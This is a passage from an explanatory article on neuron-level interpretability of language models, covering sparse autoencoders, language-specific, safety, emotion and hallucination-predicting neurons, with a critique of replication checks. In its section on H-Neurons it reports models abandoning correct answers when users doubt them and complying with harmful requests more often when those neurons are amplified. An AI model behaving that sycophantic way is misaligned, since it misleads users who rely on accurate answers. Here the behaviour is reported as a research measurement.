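Here x is the list of activations, each f is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each a is the strength of that feature for the current input. The autoencoder learns more features than x has dimensions, and training keeps most of their strengths at zero. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to unpack superposition. The method leaves the model's own weights unchanged, and researchers can apply it to neuron activations, the hidden state or the output of a block.

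In the triangle example, an ideal autoencoder would learn the three directions w₁, w₂ and w₃. When feature 2 is present, the activations (−0.5, 0.87) become the strengths (0, 1, 0). Feature 2 involves both neurons but has a single entry in this new list. Subtracting a₂f₂ removes feature 2 when it is present and changes nothing when only feature 1 or 3 is present, because a₂ is zero in those cases. Zeroing a neuron cannot do this, as the ablation table showed.

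Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the idea to a small one-layer language model and reported that people found the learned features much easier to interpret than the model's neurons. This is a reason to use the features to describe the model, but the model itself may not use them. The autoencoder is trained for accurate reconstruction and few active features, and neither requires that a feature play a separate role in the model.

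Critics in 2025 and 2026 reported that random baselines can match sparse autoencoders on some benchmarks. A good score on those benchmarks is therefore not evidence that the autoencoder found structure created by the model's training, though the learned features may still be meaningful. Clear themes along random directions had weakened the evidence from top-activating images in the same way. Wang and colleagues raise the practical objection that each layer under study needs its own autoencoder. They also cite a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues that found mixed gains over probing the model directly.

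### The case for neurons

Other researchers think neurons were abandoned too soon. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported in 2025 that circuits in language models are sparse in neuron coordinates, meaning a small share of the neurons can account for a behaviour without a new set of features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, also from 2025, makes a similar case about readability. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error and requires no second network.

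These findings don't require each neuron to have one meaning. The circuit for "social security" could be as small as three neurons in a layer of thousands, even though each responds to many other phrases. A short list of such polysemantic neurons may be enough to trace how a model reaches an answer, but changing them will also affect whatever else they represent.

The choice of unit changes how to interpret the earlier results for each kind of neuron. A concept neuron such as unit 150 in VGG-16 may reflect a feature whose direction happens to lie close to that unit's axis. Its label would then be roughly right, and its other responses would be interference or other features that share the axis. Combinations of 8 to 16 units tracked many visual concepts better than single units did, as one would expect if most feature directions lie between the axes.

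The four or so knowledge neurons found for a fact could be the largest parts of a pattern that includes many smaller ones. Zeroing them would then weaken the answer without removing it, and would also affect unrelated facts. Researchers have observed both effects. The fact might still be compact when described as one direction or a few autoencoder features. However, the model could instead hold the fact in several separate places, which would also fit these observations, and then no change of unit would make it compact.

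When many skill neurons each predict whether a review is favourable, they may all be reading from one direction in the hidden state. A researcher could test this by removing that direction and checking whether the neurons all lose their predictive power. If they do, that direction describes the skill more compactly than a list of neurons does. If some neurons still predict the answer, the model holds the information in more than one form.

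## Neurons for languages, safety and hallucination, and whether they are unique, 2024 onwards

Since 2024, researchers have also looked for neurons behind broader behaviours, such as writing in French, refusing dangerous requests or making up an answer. Zhang and colleagues list more than 200 papers on locating and changing parts of language models, with uses including safety and multilingual ability. These broader behaviours have no single correct word whose probability researchers can track, so most studies of them compare each neuron's activity under different conditions.

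### Neurons for languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that are active mainly in one or two languages. They ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through Llama 2, 100 million tokens for each, and recorded the share of tokens on which each neuron was active. They then rescaled a neuron's seven shares to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy:

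entropy = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + q₃ log q₃ + …)

Here qₖ is the rescaled share for language k. With three languages, a neuron that is equally active in all of them has an entropy of 1.10. A neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 10% of tokens in each of the other two languages has rescaled shares of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and an entropy of 0.74. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that were not often active in any language.

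In the 70-billion-parameter model, this selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons, mostly in the first and last few layers. Each language had between 5,000 and 6,200, except English, which had 836. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer neurons specific to English because English dominates the training text. Neurons used for English may also be active in other languages, in which case the entropy rule would exclude them.

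To test the neurons, Tang and colleagues set those for one language to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to everyday questions from 1 to 10. The table shows four of the languages.

| Neurons at zero | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
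| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Performance in each language fell most when that language's own neurons were zeroed, and zeroing random neurons made little difference. But zeroing the Spanish neurons harmed French almost as much as zeroing the French ones did, so many of these neurons seem to be used for related languages. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) also found more overlap within a language family. Chinese and Japanese are not related but share many characters, and about 25% of their neurons were the same.

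Llama 2 often answers in English when asked a question in another language. When Tang and colleagues raised a language's neurons to their average activation for that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 79% to 100% for Japanese.

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked neurons by average precision, as Suau and colleagues had done for expert units. For each of six languages they took the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons, because a neuron with unusually low activation on German text also identifies German. They define "neuron" more broadly than Tang and colleagues, counting 1.36 million in the smallest Llama 2 model compared with about 352,000.

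Kojima and colleagues fixed the 2,000 neurons at their typical values for a language and had the model write 100 texts without a prompt. On average, the share of texts in the chosen language rose from 9% to 88% in the small multilingual model XGLM, and from 12% to 93% in a version of BLOOM, another multilingual model. In Llama 2 7B it rose only from 15% to 36%. This share doesn't measure whether the texts make sense. One Spanish example is a list of South American countries, several of them repeated.

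They also report that any two languages shared fewer than 5% of their neurons. In XGLM, Chinese and Japanese shared 27 of 2,000, when two random sets would share about 18. These overlaps are far below the 25% that Tang and colleagues found, and the selection rules may explain much of the gap. When ranking neurons for Chinese, Kojima and colleagues treat Japanese texts as negative examples, so a neuron that responds to both languages gets a lower score. Tang and colleagues' entropy rule accepts neurons that respond to two languages.

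### Language neurons in other tasks

If these neurons hold a model's ability in a language, strengthening them might help with languages in which the model is weak. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on English examples of two tasks and tested them in other languages. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) and answering questions about a passage (XQuAD). During the tests, they fixed the activations of the neurons for the language being tested at various values, such as their average on Wikipedia text in that language.

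On XNLI, the best settings improved accuracy by less than one point, and some made it much worse. Training the language neurons and no others didn't help either, nor did training random ones. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers each time, which may have been enough to learn the task without training any neurons.

They also report that setting language neurons to zero made the models worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected performance on the tasks. This holds for XNLI, where Llama 3.1 lost at most 1.5 points, but not for XQuAD, where zeroing the neurons chosen by the entropy rule cut Llama 3.1's exact answers from 56% to 33% in Chinese and from 38% to 23% in Hindi. These neurons may matter more for producing an answer in the language than for choosing a category.

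Mondal and colleagues also selected neurons by how often their activation exceeds a high percentile, and this method picked largely different neurons. Zeroing these neurons left the XQuAD scores for Chinese and Hindi almost unchanged. The two methods may disagree because a language has several sets of neurons, or because the second method is faulty. The printed formula compares each neuron with its own 90th percentile in the same language, which every neuron exceeds 10% of the time, so the ranking would be arbitrary if they used the formula as printed.

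### Safety and emotional speech

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons responsible for safe behaviour, such as not producing harmful content. They selected neurons by comparing activations while models were writing, and tested them by replacing their activations. Replacing the activations of about 5% of the neurons restored 90% of the safe behaviour.

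Five percent is a much larger share than in the other studies, equal to about 17,600 neurons in a model with 352,000. The neurons that mattered most for safety overlapped significantly with those that mattered most for helpfulness, but the two behaviours needed different patterns of activation in the shared neurons. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why training a model to be safer can make it less helpful. The results also mean that many of these neurons aren't used only for safety, and that their pattern of activation matters as much as which neurons are identified.

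In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) asked three speech-generating models to repeat a neutral recording in an angry, happy, sad or surprised voice without changing the words. They recorded activations only from successful attempts and selected 0.5% of the neurons for each emotion. The best of their four selection rules ranked neurons by how much more often they were active for one emotion than for the next most frequent one.

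In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, doubling the activations of the neurons for an emotion raised the share of recordings with the right emotion by 4.3 percentage points according to one automatic judge and 3.6 according to another. Doubling the activations of random neurons, or of neurons for a different emotion, raised it by at most about half a point. Twenty listeners judged the altered version better at conveying the emotion in 62% of comparisons and the original better in 27%.

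However, the word error rate also rose from 19% to 30%, compared with 23% for random neurons. Tripling the activations had a larger effect on emotion but raised the error rate to 204%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. The method had almost no effect in MiniCPM-o 4.5, and in Kimi-Audio the two judges disagreed widely, with gains of 1.2 and 7.7 points.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the selection for Qwen using attempts that people, rather than an automatic judge, had accepted as successful. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets, which is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.118. Only about a fifth of each set therefore appeared in the other, though this is well above chance. The second set still raised the share of right emotions by 3.2 and 2.9 points, so an emotion can have more than one effective set of neurons.

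### Neurons that predict made-up answers

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucination in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They left out questions the model declined to answer.

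For each neuron they measured the size of its output relative to the output of its whole layer. In the notation for feed-forward layers,

contribution = length of mᵢvᵢ / length of FFN(x)

They averaged this over the tokens of the answer itself, such as a name, and trained a probe with an L1 penalty to distinguish false answers from true ones. The neurons with positive weights in the probe are the "H-Neurons". The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent (chance is 50) for four of the models, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in brackets.

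| Model | Share of neurons | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The probe had seen only trivia questions, so its success on biomedical ones suggests that it picked up something general about false answers. It did worse than guessing only in Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about invented things. The other models' results on those questions are also hard to interpret, because a truthful response has to admit ignorance and the probe may be detecting whether the model gave an answer at all. Random neurons reached 81% in Mistral 7B.

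Random neurons are a weak baseline, as in earlier studies, and Gao and colleagues did not report a probe trained on all the neurons except the H-Neurons.

They also applied the probes to the base models, before the training that turned them into assistants. The probes still ranked false answers above true ones more often than chance, so whatever the probes detect seems to arise in pre-training.

### Turning H-Neurons up and down

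Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of "over-compliance": accepting a false premise, following misleading information in the prompt, giving up a correct answer when the user doubted it, and complying with a harmful request. All four generally became more common as the factor rose, although not steadily in every model. They conclude that H-Neurons promote a general tendency to comply, which includes answering when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

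The effects were moderate. Each one-unit increase in the factor raised compliance by an average of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these figures are percentage points, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about seven to nine points.

Gao and colleagues described no random-neuron control for these interventions, although they used one for the probes. Amplifying any set of influential neurons could make a model less accurate, and a less accurate model may also accept more false premises and abandon more correct answers. The test of misleading information also has a problem, because its prompts ask the model to answer from the information provided, so a model that relies on that information is following instructions.

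### Two nearly identical neurons

The L1 penalty that made the H-Neuron lists short also makes them unreliable when neurons are correlated. Suppose neurons A and B both rise when an answer is false, and B's activation is always 98% of A's. A probe that needs a signal equal to A's activation can put all its weight on A, put it all on B, or split it between them. These options give the same predictions but have different L1 penalties.

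| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of absolute weights) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

With the L1 penalty, the best solution keeps A and drops B. If B happened to be 2% stronger in another sample of questions, the same procedure would keep B and drop A. The two runs would then select different neurons, even though they had found the same information. With the L2 penalty, the best solution divides the weight almost equally, so it keeps both neurons.

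The model itself might use only B. A researcher who zeroed A after the first run would then see no effect and might conclude that the model didn't use the information.

Dalvi and colleagues' probe combined the two penalties, but the one that found the 2017 sentiment unit had only an L1 penalty.

### Five checks on the H-Neurons

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues tested how much this problem affects H-Neurons in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version, which each have 348,160 feed-forward neurons. They ran it separately on trivia questions (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions typed into a search engine (NQ-Open), and selected between 2 and 10 neurons each time.

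Detection replicated in Gemma, where a probe trained and tested on trivia scored a false answer higher than a true one in 81% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 97% for biomedical questions but only 63% for search-engine questions.

Cavus and colleagues say that their results for trivia and biomedical questions exceed the original ones, but they compare two different measures. The fairest comparison is between the accuracies of probes trained only on trivia. For Gemma 3 4B, the probe from Cavus and colleagues reached 71% on trivia, 78% on biomedical questions and 65% on search-engine questions, while Gao and colleagues reported 77%, 71% and 71%. The new study also counted refusals as wrong answers, so its "hallucinated" group could include questions that the model had declined ten times, and its probes may partly detect refusals.

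The five checks were as follows:

1. **Correlation.** For each selected neuron, they looked for an unselected neuron whose contribution correlated with it above 0.7 in either direction.
2. **Resampling.** They repeated the selection on five random resamples of the training questions and measured the Jaccard overlap between the resulting sets.
3. **Sparse and dense probes.** They trained a second probe with an L2 penalty and counted how many of the selected neurons were also among its top neurons.
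4. **Random neurons.** They compared the effect of zeroing the selected neurons with that of zeroing as many random ones from the same layers.
5. **Other datasets and models.** They counted how many neurons the searches on different datasets and models had in common.

The table shows the results of the first three checks in Gemma.

| Questions | Selected neurons with a correlated partner | Overlap between resampled sets | Selected neurons also at the top of the dense probe |
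|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Search-engine | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a partner, as we would expect if the sparse probe had often picked one neuron from a group of similar ones. But two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variation, so a partner at that level could not fully replace the selected neuron. The strongest correlation, 0.97, is close to the example of neurons A and B.

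Two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share about six. The selection is therefore far from random, but several of the neurons listed after a single run would be different with another sample of questions. Cavus and colleagues wanted an overlap of at least 0.7, which they describe as a guideline.

The disagreement between sparse and dense probes is weaker evidence. If ten similar neurons carry the same signal, a dense probe gives each about a tenth of the weight, so a neuron with less information but no copies may rank above all of them. Low overlap between the neurons the two probes rank highest is therefore a sign of correlated neurons, which the first check measures more directly.

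In the last check, the trivia and biomedical searches in Gemma shared four neurons, the trivia and search-engine searches shared one, and the biomedical and search-engine searches shared none. Even so, the probe trained on search-engine questions ranked false biomedical answers above true ones in 81% of pairs. Two sets with no neurons in common can therefore both detect false biomedical answers, which is the clearest evidence in the study that the selected neurons are not unique.

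A few neurons may still be special. Neuron 4146 in layer 16, for example, appeared in both the trivia and biomedical searches in Gemma and again in the biomedical search in MedGemma, but Cavus and colleagues did not test the effect of ablating it alone.

### Suppression compared with random neurons

The fourth check provides the only control for changing H-Neurons. Cavus and colleagues zeroed or doubled the selected neurons and measured accuracy on 500 questions in each of five runs.

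| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-Neurons at zero | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

They conclude that suppressing H-Neurons has a significant effect that suppressing random neurons does not. The figures don't support such a firm conclusion. In Gemma, zeroing the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, more than half as much. The difference of one point is five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a larger change than the 0.9-point fall from zeroing the H-Neurons.

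The significance test compares the suppressed model with the unchanged one (p < 0.001 in Gemma and p = 0.026 in MedGemma). It shows that zeroing the H-Neurons had an effect, but not that the effect was larger than that of zeroing other neurons. To show that, the researchers would need results from many random sets of neurons, to see how often zeroing one has as large an effect.

The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. If H-Neurons make a model answer when it should admit ignorance, zeroing them might make it refuse more often, including on questions it would have answered correctly. Those refusals could lower accuracy, but so could slight general damage to the model, and accuracy also fell when the researchers doubled the neurons' activations. Counting refusals separately would help distinguish these explanations. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether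 the models' general abilities suffered.

A small effect is not surprising with only seven or nine neurons. In Onami and colleagues' tests of legal and other questions, zeroing up to 100 of the most influential neurons did little harm, and accuracy fell sharply only as the number zeroed rose from about 100 to 1,000. The small effect therefore doesn't rule out a larger one from a longer list of H-Neurons, but it leaves the causal claim with much less support than the claim that these neurons predict false answers.

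### Checks in the earlier studies

Cavus and colleagues propose their five checks as a minimum standard for claims about small sets of neurons. The studies of knowledge neurons and skill neurons had already included some of these checks, or similar ones.

| Check | Knowledge neurons (Dai and colleagues) | Skill neurons (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with unselected neurons | Not reported | Not reported |
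| Stability | Kept only neurons that most phrasings of a fact shared | Averaged scores over five prompt tunings |
| Sparse and dense probes | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Control neurons | Highly active neurons for zeroing, random ones for editing | Random neurons, and neurons for other tasks |
| Overlap | Between facts with the same or different relations | Between tasks |

The comparison of probes doesn't apply because neither study selected neurons with a sparse probe. Wang and colleagues scored each neuron separately, so two nearly identical neurons would get similar scores and both would rank highly. This makes their lists less arbitrary, but the lists may contain many copies of the same signal. The stability measures are weaker than resampling because averaging and filtering hide how much the results varied.

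Cavus and colleagues note that the original safety-neuron study found stable sets in repeated trials and measured their overlap with helpfulness neurons. The original H-Neurons study tested its probes on new datasets but did not check whether separate searches would select the same neurons. None of the five checks involves removing the selected neurons and searching again for another set that works equally well.
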